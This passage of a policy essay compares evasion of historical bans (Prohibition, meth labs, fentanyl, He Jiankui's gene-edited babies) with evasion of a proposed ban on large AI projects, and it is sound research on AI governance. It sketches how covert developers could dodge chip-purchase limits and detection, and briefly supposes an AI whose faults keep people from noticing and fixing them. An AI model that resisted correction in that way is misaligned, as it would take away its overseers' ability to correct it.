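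Each measure can mislead. Cirrhosis often kills people many years after they start drinking heavily, so deaths lag behind increases in drinking. Arrests depend on how strict the police are. Poisonous alcohol could raise deaths without anyone drinking more, which would make the recovery in drinking look larger than it was.

Economists also disagree about how much of the fall the national ban caused, since wartime restrictions and state bans came before it. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, compared states and found that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20 per cent, while state bans had done very little. One explanation Miron offers is that evasion was cheap because illegal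 sellers, although they had to hide, paid no taxes and ignored regulations.

### Poisoned alcohol

Since 1906, federal law had exempted industrial alcohol from the tax on drinks only if manufacturers made it undrinkable. When smuggling from abroad became harder during Prohibition, gangs stole industrial alcohol and tried to make it drinkable. The government responded by requiring more poison. This was public knowledge, and National Geographic's *Americans knew their booze was poisoned—and drank it anyway* mentions a New York Times headline about the plan to double the dose.

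Poisoned alcohol killed New Yorkers over Christmas 1926, with counts of 11 and 23 given in *1926* (Blanchard, 2025), a compilation of reports on the incident. According to Time magazine, a critic named Edwards called the government's policy of poisoning industrial alcohol "legalized murder". Wayne Wheeler of the Anti-Saloon League, which had campaigned for Prohibition, replied that anyone who drank industrial alcohol was "a deliberate suicide". Snopes found no good evidence that the government set out to kill drinkers, but officials knew that people would die and continued anyway.

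National Geographic says that tainted alcohol had killed more than 10,000 Americans by 1933, or over 700 a year. Bootleggers sold dangerous alcohol of their own making, although some popular accounts blame all these deaths on the government's additives. The government used the additives to enforce Prohibition, so deaths from them are weak evidence that illegal producers were careless.

A poisoning in 1930 is better evidence, because the need to fool inspectors led directly to the harm. Jamaica ginger, a patent medicine that contained a lot of alcohol, left tens of thousands of Americans with weak or paralysed legs. Federal rules required makers to keep it too bitter to drink for pleasure. Two Boston suppliers replaced some of the ginger with a nearly tasteless industrial chemical that passed the inspectors' test. They apparently did not know that it damaged nerves.

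### Methamphetamine laboratories

Starting in the 1990s, a federal health agency collected reports of chemical spills, leaks and fires from several American states. The reports covered both lawful industry and illegal laboratories, so they allow a rough comparison of the two.

*Acute Public Health Consequences of Methamphetamine Laboratories* (Cooper, Rice and colleagues, 2005) analysed reports of chemical incidents from 16 states between January 2000 and June 2004. It found 1,791 incidents connected with making methamphetamine, an illegal stimulant. About 10 per cent of these involved a fire or explosion. People were hurt in 31 per cent of them, compared with 7 per cent of the other incidents. The methamphetamine incidents injured 947 people, nine of whom died.

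The percentages measure only how often an incident injured somebody. Nobody knows how many illegal laboratories operated without an incident, so the percentages don't show that these laboratories were four times as dangerous as lawful plants. Police officers, who often entered without protective equipment, made up 56 per cent of the injured.

The result also depends heavily on which states are included. *Injuries from Methamphetamine-Related Chemical Incidents*, by Melnikova, Orr and colleagues, used the same reporting system and its successor, but for only five states. People were hurt in 4.8 per cent of those states' methamphetamine incidents between 2001 and 2004, compared with 7 per cent of ordinary chemical incidents in the larger study. The five states do not include Washington or Missouri, which had the most incidents in the larger study. States may have differed in what they reported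 as well as in how dangerous their laboratories were.

Selection effects are unusually easy to see here. Cooper and colleagues cite an estimate that authorities discovered 20 to 30 per cent of known laboratories because of a fire or explosion. If every fire exposed its laboratory and police found a tenth of the others, fires at only about 3 per cent of laboratories would account for a quarter of discoveries.

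The five-state data are more useful for showing what happened when authorities tightened an existing ban. In 2005 and 2006, state and federal laws restricted sales of the medicines that methamphetamine makers used as ingredients. Incidents became less frequent, but makers learned to get around the limits by buying permitted amounts in many shops, often with false identification or other people's help. Around 2008 they also adopted a small-scale production method that caused more burns. The yearly averages in the table come from the totals that Melnikova and colleagues give for each period.

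| Period | Incidents per year | Incidents in which someone was hurt | People hurt per year | People burned per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001–2004, before the limits | about 167 | 4.8% | 14 | 3.5 |
| 2005–2007, new limits | about 73 | 5.0% | 15 | 1 |
| 2008–2012, makers get round them | about 87 | 10.1% | 12 | 5.4 |

The limits roughly halved the number of incidents but barely changed the number of people hurt, so more people were hurt per incident. Production was illegal in all three periods, so this increase probably reflects the pressure on producers rather than illegality itself. This is some of the clearest evidence that stricter enforcement can push evaders toward more dangerous methods, though it is based on only 44 people burned in five states.

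Stricter laws also moved some of the problem elsewhere. After Mississippi began requiring a prescription for the ingredients in 2010, police there seized fewer laboratories, but incidents increased in neighbouring Louisiana. Eventually, most production for the American market moved to large laboratories in Mexico. The American government closed the reporting programme in 2014, so the record ends there (Melnikova, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *National Toxic Substances Incidents Program*).

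### Fentanyl and its adulterants

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that hospitals use as a painkiller and anaesthetic. Illegal fentanyl, most of it smuggled from Mexico, started to kill large numbers of Americans after 2013. Deaths peaked around 2022 and have fallen sharply since.

| Period | All US overdose deaths | Deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 105,007 | about 74,100 |
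| 2024 | 79,384 | about 48,700 |
| 2025 | 69,973 | about 38,100 |
| Year to March 2026 | 67,798 | no figure |

The totals for 2023 and 2024 come from Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations*. El Colombiano's *Muertes por sobredosis de fentanilo cayeron 34 % en Estados Unidos* gives the 2025 total and the first two synthetic-opioid figures. The third synthetic-opioid figure is from the White House, as reported by tuzarapost (2026) in *Fentanyl Deaths Plunge 22% as Trump White House Touts Crackdown*. The latest total is a provisional CDC estimate, which is 12.3 per cent lower than a year earlier according to HealthDay's *CDC Launches New Channel To Track US Overdose Deaths And Provide Resources* (2026). The decline is uneven, with deaths rising in 430 counties and falling in 842, according to Jennings (2026) in *U.S.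 drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*.

Nobody has established why overdose deaths fell. The White House credits border security and its campaign against drug gangs, but the decline began in 2023, well before President Trump returned to office (WGCU's *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims about who deserves credit* (2026)). Researchers also point to wider access to naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, and to a deal with China that disrupted the supply of chemicals used to make fentanyl. Jennings notes that the CDC has not measured how much each factor contributed. Selling fentanyl on the street was illegal both while deaths rose and while they fell, so the ban alone cannot explain the death toll.

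Buyers still cannot know what they are taking. In April 2026 the CDC warned that medetomidine, an animal sedative, had appeared in fentanyl in 18 states and Washington, D.C. Detections rose by 3,000 per cent between 2023 and 2025, according to Medical Daily's *Deadly New Sedative Found in Street Drugs Across 18 States* (2026). Naloxone does not reverse medetomidine's effects, and withdrawal can be life-threatening. Researchers in Philadelphia tracked the share of patients in opioid-related admissions at two hospitals who received dexmedetomidine, a closely related hospital drug that can treat this withdrawal. That share rose from 5.8 per cent before the spring of 2024 to 31.7 per cent by the third quarter of 2025 (HealthDay, *Withdrawal From Medetomidine Increasingly Seen in ICUs*, 2026).

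Producers also change the drugs to evade the law. CBS News' *Drug cartels tweak molecules to make new synthetic opioids* (November 2026) reports that cartels do this by altering one molecule at a time. Congress permanently banned fentanyl-related substances as a class in 2025, but that class doesn't include nitazenes, another family of opioids. The draft AI treaty defines AI very broadly to avoid this kind of gap.

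### Does prohibition make drugs stronger?

Opponents of drug bans often claim that prohibition favours more potent products. They call this the "Iron Law of Prohibition". The economist Mark Thornton made the case in *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* (1991), published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes such bans.

Smugglers have to hide the whole volume of a product, but their customers mainly want the active ingredient. Suppose hiding one litre of any drink costs h. If a share s of the drink is alcohol, hiding enough of it to supply one litre of pure alcohol costs h ÷ s, which is 20h for beer at 5 per cent but only about 2.2h for whiskey at 45 per cent. The more it costs to hide each litre, the cheaper whiskey becomes relative to beer.

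Prices during Prohibition fit this pattern. Thornton cites figures in which beer rose by more than 700 per cent and spirits by 270 per cent, so the price of spirits relative to beer fell by more than half. He also finds that people drank more spirits than before the ban but less alcohol overall. The price figures come from Irving Fisher, an economist who supported Prohibition and used the higher prices to argue that it was working. Miron later found some evidence that prices may not have risen much, which would mean that hiding added little to sellers' costs and that the mechanism was weak.

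Modern opioids fit the theory in one respect. Fentanyl is up to 50 times more potent than heroin, so a smuggler can fit the same number of doses in a far smaller package. Carfentanil, a sedative for elephants and other large animals, is up to 100 times more potent than fentanyl, and the number of carfentanil samples has roughly tripled since 2024, according to Infobae's *La Casa Blanca alerta por aumento de análogos del fentanilo* (2026). But potency isn't all that matters to smugglers. Carfentanil has not replaced fentanyl, and authorities have linked it to only about 600 deaths since 2023. Traffickers who kill too many customers lose sales and attract the police, and very strong drugs are hard to dilute evenly.

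Recent trends also fit the theory poorly. Tanz and colleagues used urine tests from people in addiction treatment to track fentanyl's strength. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, concentrations fell by 38 per cent in the Northeast, 34 per cent in the Midwest and 65 per cent in the South. In the West they first fell by 59 per cent, then rose to about 50 per cent above their starting level as powder replaced weaker counterfeit pills. These results are indirect, because a patient's urine also reflects how much fentanyl they took and how recently. Still, all four regions were under the same federal ban. The White House claims that pressure on traffickers made pills weaker, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

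Legal markets can also favour stronger products. In Washington State, where the first legal cannabis shops opened in 2014, highly concentrated extracts more than doubled their share of sales between October 2014 and September 2016 (Smart and colleagues, 2017). Prohibition probably pushes smugglers toward compact products, but customers' tastes and production costs can matter more.

### Lawful makers

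In 2012, injections from the New England Compounding Center (NECC), a licensed Massachusetts pharmacy, caused an outbreak of fungal meningitis and other infections. The CDC counted 753 cases and 64 deaths in 20 states. Compounding pharmacies mix medicines for individual patients, so they did not have to meet the same standards as drug manufacturers. NECC shipped drugs in bulk, and its staff invented patient names to make the orders look like individual prescriptions. Under the definition used here, the company was evading a rule, even though regulators knew where it was and had received complaints about it for a decade.

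The authorities responded quickly once people fell ill. A Tennessee doctor reported the first known case on 18 September, and NECC recalled the injections on 26 September. Health departments then used its customer records to contact nearly all of the roughly 14,000 patients who might have received one.

Lawful factories have accidents too. *Risk factors for acute chemical releases with public health consequences* mentions an explosion at a pharmaceutical supply plant in Kinston, North Carolina. The explosion killed six workers in January 2003, compared with nine people killed in all the methamphetamine incidents that Cooper and colleagues studied.

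In 1937, a legal medicine caused a disaster much like the Jamaica ginger poisoning. An American company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing whether its solvent was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. The law did not require safety tests, so the government could prosecute the company only for calling the product an elixir when it contained no alcohol. Congress required safety testing the next year. Both makers used an ingredient they had not tested, but only the Jamaica ginger makers were breaking a ban. A lack of safety standards can therefore explain this kind of disaster even when the product is legal, though the Jamaica ginger makers also needed to fool inspectors.

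The 1937 case also shows how a lawful maker's records can save lives. Federal inspectors used them to trace the shipments and recovered almost all of the elixir, whereas there is usually no way to recall a batch of street fentanyl.

A ban may also affect who makes a drug. *Injury associated with methamphetamine use*, a review of medical research, says that many makers may be heavy users themselves and that researchers have reported them regularly taking risks with dangerous chemicals. Legal production would not make these people more careful, but licensed companies would probably replace them. Ordinary pharmaceutical plants already make a lawful version of methamphetamine, which American doctors occasionally prescribe for attention disorders. If illegality keeps competent producers away, it makes production less safe even if no individual producer behaves differently.

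Comparing legal and illegal supply gives some further evidence. In 2019 and early 2020, a lung disease caused by vaping hospitalized or killed about 2,800 Americans. Investigators mainly blamed an oily thickener in illegal cannabis products. Wing and colleagues (2020) found 1.7 cases per million people in states where adults could legally buy cannabis for recreation, and 8.1 per million in states that banned cannabis. The study does not prove that legal shops caused the difference, since the two groups of states also differ in other ways.

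Removing a legal option can do the reverse. In 2010 the manufacturer of the painkiller OxyContin made its pills harder to crush and misuse. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) concluded that each death this prevented was replaced by a heroin death, because users switched to an illegal drug of unknown strength. Product standards also don't control how many people become addicted. OxyContin was a legal product of consistent quality, and it helped start the opioid epidemic.

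### Why a ban on large AI projects is different

Millions of Americans wanted to drink during Prohibition, and many fentanyl users are physically dependent on the drug. When police close one supplier, the remaining ones gain customers, and new suppliers have a reason to start. Closing an AI project that needs tens of thousands of chips would not attract replacements in the same way. Few organisations could afford such a project, and a government building one in secret would not need to sell anything.

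A secret project without customers would also be harder to find than an individual drug dealer. Dealers must let strangers know what they sell, which makes them easy for police to find. Police therefore catch many dealers, though the trade continues. Enforcers of an AI ban might have only a few projects to find, but they might get very little help from the public.

The two kinds of ban also need different rates of success. If Prohibition cut drinking by 30 to 40 per cent, it prevented a good deal of liver disease, and public health officials could reasonably count that as an achievement. A ban on superintelligence that stopped 40 per cent of attempts would have failed, because a single successful attempt could cause the disaster the ban was meant to prevent.

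Drug markets would be a much better guide if capable AI became cheap to train, as it may if better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed. Thousands of small groups could then afford to break the ban, and many people might pay for models without safety restrictions. Methamphetamine makers got around limits on ingredients by sending friends to a dozen pharmacies. AI developers could get around limits on chip purchases by sending friends to a dozen chip sellers, and could keep each cluster below the size they must declare.

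A shortage of chips might also give evaders a reason to look for methods that get more capability from each one, just as smugglers prefer drugs with more doses per kilogram. The comparison is imperfect because chips are expensive, so lawful developers already want to use fewer of them.

In one respect, an illegal market in AI models would be harder to control than one in drugs. Drugs are used up and have to be replaced, so closing a laboratory reduces the supply at least for a while. Customers of an illegal AI developer could keep and share copies of a model even after police had arrested everyone who trained it.

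## The gene-edited babies of 2018

Unlike most people who made illegal alcohol or methamphetamine, He Jiankui was a scientist. He was a biophysicist with an American doctorate and his own laboratory at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, China. In October 2018, twin girls were born whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos. They were the first people known to carry edited genes that their children could inherit.

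He Jiankui used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Doctors can lawfully test it on a patient's blood cells, because the patient's children won't inherit those changes. Changes to an embryo can be inherited, because they can reach every cell, including eggs or sperm. Many countries therefore forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, even if they allow scientists to study one in a laboratory.

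### What bound him

No treaty on embryo editing bound China in 2018. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 prohibits interventions meant to change the genes of a person's descendants, but China had not joined it. Chinese ethical guidelines from 2003 forbade researchers from placing an edited embryo in a womb, but they were not legally binding, according to *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021). China's guideline for fertility treatment also prohibited altering embryos' genes for reproduction. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) reports that people who broke rules of this kind often faced only a warning or an official notice of criticism. Two other rules that mattered in this case required an ethics committee to approve research on people and barred clinics from giving fertility treatment to people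 with HIV.

*Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* (Liu, 2020) cites a survey of 39 countries in which 25 banned human genome editing by law and four, including China, banned it only through guidelines. In the United States, the experiment would have been illegal without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to Stanford Law School's *The First Gene-edited Babies*.

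Scientists had also tried to restrain each other. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* quotes a 2015 international summit's statement that any clinical use would be "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. But in early 2017, a committee of the US National Academies wrote that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were vague. He Jiankui later told Alta Charo, a bioethicist who had worked on the committee's report, that he had met all the criteria.

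Chinese investigators concluded that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval and got around the rule on HIV. Both acts would be evasion in the sense used here. Ignoring a scientific consensus is not, because the consensus was not binding.

### What he hid

He Jiankui intended to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, so that the children would resist the virus for life. He recruited couples through a Beijing AIDS group. In each couple, the husband had HIV and the wife did not.

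In January 2019, investigators in Guangdong province reported that He Jiankui had begun secretly assembling a team in June 2016 and had used forged ethics papers to recruit eight couples. They also said that healthy people had taken blood tests in place of the participants, which hid the HIV infections from the clinic. Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019) notes that the investigators released no proof of these charges.

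The March 2017 approval form carried seven signatures from a Shenzhen hospital's ethics committee. The hospital said the committee had never met about the experiment and that somebody had probably forged the signatures. The committee's chairman had once been a director of a company founded by He Jiankui, so even a genuine approval would not have been independent.

Some of the doctors who treated the couples may not have known about the editing either. Jeanne O'Brien, a fertility specialist quoted in MIT Technology Review's *China’s CRISPR babies* (2019), thinks the project needed only one willing embryologist, because everything else looked like ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

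In public, He Jiankui spoke as a cautious researcher. At a meeting in California in January 2017, he said that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be extremely irresponsible. Five weeks later he submitted his ethics application. That July he warned another conference that a single failure might kill the whole field, but did not mention that couples had already joined his trial.

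### The colleagues who knew

Ryan Ferrell, a publicist for He Jiankui, listed about 60 people outside the project who knew or suspected what He was doing before the public did. They included several prominent American scientists. The table is based on Science's account of what some of them learned and how they responded.

| Person | What he knew | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stephen Quake, Stanford, a former supervisor | the plan early on, and the pregnancy in April 2018 | advised against it, then urged him to get proper approval; congratulated him on the pregnancy |
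| Craig Mello, Nobel laureate and adviser to his company | the pregnancy | objected that the edit met no real medical need, and asked not to hear more |
| Matthew Porteus, Stanford | the plan, in January 2018 | argued against it for at least half an hour and assumed he had succeeded |
| William Hurlbut, Stanford ethicist | the plan | tried to slow him down over several conversations |
| Steve Lombardi, business consultant | the plan, in August 2017 | warned him about the ethics, but approached investors for a related company |

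Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate, attended the first consent meeting in June 2017. Deem's lawyers later said he had not met the parents of any of the edited children. Stanford cleared its three researchers but did not publish details of its review.

Most of these men did not approve of the experiment, yet none of them appears to have alerted a regulator. Porteus and Hurlbut thought they were talking about a plan, because He Jiankui did not tell them that the trial had begun. It was also unclear whom a scientist in California should tell about an experiment in Shenzhen. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) proposes an international body to receive such reports.

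Officials may have known something too. He Jiankui wrote in a text message that he and someone he called a mayor had discussed when to announce the birth. The Harvard geneticist George Church finds it inconceivable that the Chinese government was surprised, but he offers no direct evidence. The university says it knew nothing.

### How it came out

He Jiankui wanted to publish his results in *Nature*, which requires researchers to register clinical trials before submitting a paper. On 8 November 2018, after the birth, he posted a description of the trial in a public Chinese registry. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) explains that this exposed him. Its reporter Antonio Regalado found the documents, which described a plan to transfer edited embryos into women and included genetic test results. He Jiankui declined to comment when Regalado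 called, according to CASW's *Storygram*, an annotated version of Regalado's article.

The article appeared on 25 November, 17 days after the registration. He Jiankui had planned to announce the birth a month or two later, alongside a published paper, but now he posted YouTube videos about it. The Associated Press, which he had been briefing in confidence, published its own report. The online edition of the *People's Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the experiment a historic breakthrough, then deleted its story when scientists around the world condemned the experiment. On 29 November the government ordered the work to stop (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018)).

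The project had stayed secret for about 29 months. By the time the authorities halted it, the twins were about a month old and another woman was pregnant.

On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two embryologists who had worked with him received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. All three pleaded guilty, according to *Human genome editing*. China had no specific crime of editing embryos, so the court convicted them of practising medicine without a licence. Liu notes that similar conduct carried a maximum sentence of 10 years in Britain and 20 in France.

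### How careful he was

The Stanford law professor Hank Greely (2019) condemned the experiment for its grossly unbalanced risks and benefits, highly questionable consent and apparent fraud. Lawful clinical research has to meet standards on all three.

The trial had very little medical justification. The team washed the fathers' sperm, an established way to remove HIV before fertilisation, so the children were not at risk of catching it from their fathers at conception. The edit could help only if they were exposed to the virus later in life, and there are safer ways to prevent infection.

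He Jiankui took some trouble over consent. At the first meeting, which lasted 50 minutes, he and a colleague went through the forms with two couples. But the form described the project as AIDS vaccine research. According to Chen and colleagues, it also did not explain what unintended edits might do, and he concealed his stakes in genetic testing companies. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* puts the IVF, care and allowances offered to couples at $40,000. The trial may also have been the couples' only chance of fertility treatment in China, because clinics there could not treat people with HIV.

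The evidence that the edit would work was poor. People who naturally resist HIV usually lack the same 32 DNA letters in both copies of CCR5. Neither twin had this deletion. They had new mutations with unknown effects, and one girl had an edit in only one copy. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, says that the team could have made the same edits in laboratory cells and exposed those cells to HIV before starting a pregnancy. The team instead planned to test the girls' blood after birth.

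The data also suggest that the embryos were mosaics, meaning that different cells carried different edits. He Jiankui knew about this problem from his animal experiments. His team reported finding one unintended edit, but it had tested cells removed from the embryos, and those tests could not show which edits the remaining cells carried.

Deng Hongkui of Peking University and his colleagues edited the same gene lawfully. In a study published in 2019, they disabled CCR5 in blood-forming stem cells used to treat a patient with leukaemia. The patient needed a transplant anyway, and any editing mistakes could not be passed on to children.

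However, researchers with approval can also be careless. In 1999 an 18-year-old American, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial that had passed review, and regulators later found that the researchers had not properly reported earlier side effects. He Jiankui showed an article about this death in the July 2017 talk in which he urged caution.

### What review could have caught

An independent committee that examined the plan, and then the embryo data before each transfer, would probably have stopped the experiment.

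| Lapse | Would review have caught it? |
| --- | --- |
| No medical need | very likely, since Mello and Porteus both raised this objection |
| Edits not tested against HIV | very likely, because a standard laboratory test existed |
| Misleading consent form | likely, because committees routinely read these forms |
| Undisclosed company interests | only if he declared them or somebody checked |
| Mosaic embryos | likely, because the signs were in his own data |
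| Unintended edits in untested cells | no test could rule them out, so reviewers could only refuse |
| Substitute blood tests | probably not, because committees mostly review documents |

A real committee might have done worse than this, since Zou and colleagues report that members of Chinese hospital committees often had no relevant training and that nobody clearly supervised them.

He Jiankui heard several of these objections in private, so he had good advice despite the secrecy, but he went ahead anyway. Secrecy let him avoid anyone with the power to stop him, and it delayed closer scrutiny. The gene-editing specialist Kiran Musunuru saw signs that the editing had gone wrong when he read the manuscript in November 2018, weeks after the birth.

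This case gives some support to the objection that a ban leaves dangerous work to less careful people. Better-qualified groups could have tried to create a gene-edited baby but held back. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* points out that He Jiankui had trained in physics and published one paper on CRISPR, in 2010, before anyone used it to edit human genes. But he wanted to be first, and might have rushed just as much if the experiment had been legal.

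### New laws and new companies

China's legislature added an article on human gene and embryo research to the Civil Code in May 2020. That December it made implanting edited embryos a crime. Guidelines from July 2024 still forbid clinical research on heritable editing but set out conditions under which China might allow it.

In 2019 a group of scientists that included Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, two pioneers of CRISPR, called for a moratorium on pregnancies with edited embryos. Charo doubts that a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui. The historian Benjamin Hurlbut, William Hurlbut's son, argues that the National Academies encouraged He Jiankui by failing to draw a clear line. Nobody can settle this question, but He Jiankui's claim to have met all the criteria suggests that vague conditions at least made the experiment easier to justify. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey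 of 96 countries in which 70 had clear policies against heritable editing and none permitted it.

Several American companies have nevertheless begun working toward it since 2025. Origin Genomics, in New York, tests gene editors on stem cells taken from embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Its founder, Cathy Tie, previously co-founded Manhattan Genomics, which closed in March 2026. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* also names Bootstrap Bio and Preventive. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised about $30 million from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026).

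These companies work openly. Privately funded laboratory research on embryos is legal in most American states, but Congress forbids the FDA even to consider a trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Tie hopes her data will persuade Congress to lift this ban.

Charo fears that clinics will open in countries with looser rules, as has happened with another technique. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, went to Mexico to create a baby with DNA from three people because he could not do it in the United States. He Jiankui asked Lombardi to find investors for a "genetic medical tourism" company in China or Thailand, and later discussed opening a clinic in China with Zhang. Zhang described their talks as mostly academic.

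### Silence and the wish for credit

If each of the 60 outsiders had independently had a 5 per cent chance of reporting the experiment, there would have been about a 95 per cent chance that at least one would report it (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Apparently nobody did. He Jiankui chose whom to tell, so the outsiders were not an independent sample. Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist at MIT, called the idea nuts, and He Jiankui told him nothing more. Enforcers of an AI ban should therefore not assume that whistleblowers will soon reveal a secret known to dozens of people. People might be more willing to report a project they thought endangered everyone, but they would still need to know whom to tell.

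He Jiankui's wish for scientific credit did more to expose him than his colleagues did. The same motive might expose academics or small groups who build forbidden AI, but it would be much less likely to expose a government that wanted the AI for its own use. A fertility clinic that quietly edited embryos for paying clients would have no reason to register a trial, so He Jiankui may not have been the only person to try to create gene-edited babies.

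This kind of exposure also tends to come late. He Jiankui registered his trial only after the twins' birth, when he had a success to report. An AI developer who wanted credit would probably wait until the model worked.

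## Would a secret AI project take less care than a visible one?

Critics of AI bans expect careless developers to carry on after careful ones stop, as happened with gene-editing researchers. People first made this argument about other technologies.

### From nanotechnology to AI

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that researchers should give up dangerous work in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms). He called this relinquishment, and his model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. The example was awkward because the Soviet Union had secretly continued its own biological weapons program after that decision.

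The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He wrote that abandoning broad fields would push them underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. He also thought nanotechnology was impossible to stop because it came from a great many separate projects to make things smaller.

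In an interview quoted in Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle said that if relinquishment is 99.99 per cent effective, it only ensures that the remaining 0.01 per cent develop the technology. But those people must also be able to finish the work. With AI, 0.01 per cent of the world's leading chips is about 2,000, which is enough to exceed the strictest proposed training limits but far fewer than the leading companies use.

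Kurzweil later shifts the emphasis to defense. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argues that driving research underground would leave responsible scientists without easy access to the tools they need to defend everyone else. On this view, a ban is dangerous even if the people who evade it are no more reckless than anyone else.

Kurzweil accepted some restrictions. In 2000 he supported a guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. In October 2005 he and Joy jointly opposed publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, as *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* points out. So their dispute was about how broad a ban should be. The draft AI treaty would limit research much more broadly than the narrow-sounding phrase "a ban on superintelligence" suggests.

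IEET's *Open the Future*, a 2004 essay by the futurist Jamais Cascio, uses the argument more loosely. It says that controls drive powerful technologies to secretive organizations, and names the US National Security Agency, Aum Shinrikyo and Monsanto. Monsanto was a lawful company that regulators knew well, so the list mixes evasion with ordinary corporate secrecy.

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) applied the argument to a pause in one or more Western countries. She expects illegal laboratories to form there and use computers abroad, and says they would "presumably" care much less about safety than legal ones. She also expects the least safety-conscious researchers to work for laboratories in countries without a pause, and the governments of those countries to try to leap ahead. Only the illegal laboratories would be evading the pause. A ban covering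 every major country would remove most of the other two problems.

In a summary reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Does an AI Pause make sense?* (2023), Belrose also objects that a pause would limit safety researchers to testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. Howard (2023) makes a similar case against licensing AI models in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He expects full access to the best models to go to groups rich enough to train them or unscrupulous enough to steal them. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey, lists the same worry among the arguments against a moratorium on AI systems that might have experiences of their own.

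### Why secrecy might make developers careless

A covert project has a reason to hurry. If enforcers have a 20 per cent chance each year of finding it, a year of extra safety tests cuts its chance of finishing by a fifth. Even a developer who wanted only a safe result would skip the tests unless they raised the chance that the result is safe, if it finishes, by more than a quarter, for example from 60 to over 75 per cent. But a visible developer with a 20 per cent chance each year of losing to a rival faces much the same choice, if it thinks losing is as bad as being shut down.

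*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people competed in a simple game. Unsafe choices gave a larger immediate payoff and moved a player ahead faster, but they raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. Players who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A covert project would be far behind if visible developers kept working, as they do in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, but under a complete halt it might have nobody to catch up with.

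Secret projects also have fewer people to check their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, worries about this even at companies that aren't breaking any ban. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025), he expects the first company to build AGI (AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task) to hide it from the public for months. He guesses that companies already wait three to nine months before announcing new capabilities.

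In Kokotajlo's scenario, a few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts, because each could leak the secret. He thinks the most likely result is an AI that its makers wrongly trust. He is especially worried about faults that lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them, since one such fault in a sufficiently capable system could be catastrophic.

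If each reviewer independently had a 2 per cent chance of noticing a particular fault, a group of 30 would have a 45 per cent chance of catching it, and a group of 300 would almost certainly catch it. Real reviewers share training and blind spots, so adding reviewers helps less than in this calculation, and it may not help at all if nobody knows what the fault looks like.

Kokotajlo recommends that companies give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to models in internal use. He also wants them to publish a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe, and let employees criticise it in public. He estimates that openness would bring between 10 and 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. He used to think openness would speed up a dangerous race, but he now believes rivals are already racing about as hard as they can. A project evading a ban could not follow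 any of these recommendations without exposing itself. It could still consult trusted outsiders in private, as He Jiankui did, but they would have no power to stop it.

Recruitment might matter even more. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone is unlikely to join an illegal attempt to build it, and might report an invitation. A private covert project would therefore tend to attract people who consider the danger small. This effect should be weaker in a government project, because a government could assign researchers to it regardless of their beliefs. It could also be weaker if recruits thought another country was about to finish first, because fear of a rival can persuade cautious people to take part.

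Lawful developers can also lose customers if they are caught ignoring safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this with two teams that choose in each round whether to take precautions. They share a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed, but a team caught ignoring safety gets nothing for that round. If skipping precautions doubles a team's speed, the team gets two-thirds of the benefit against a careful rival, instead of half. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and the risk of disaster, it gains only if its chance of getting caught is below 25 per cent.

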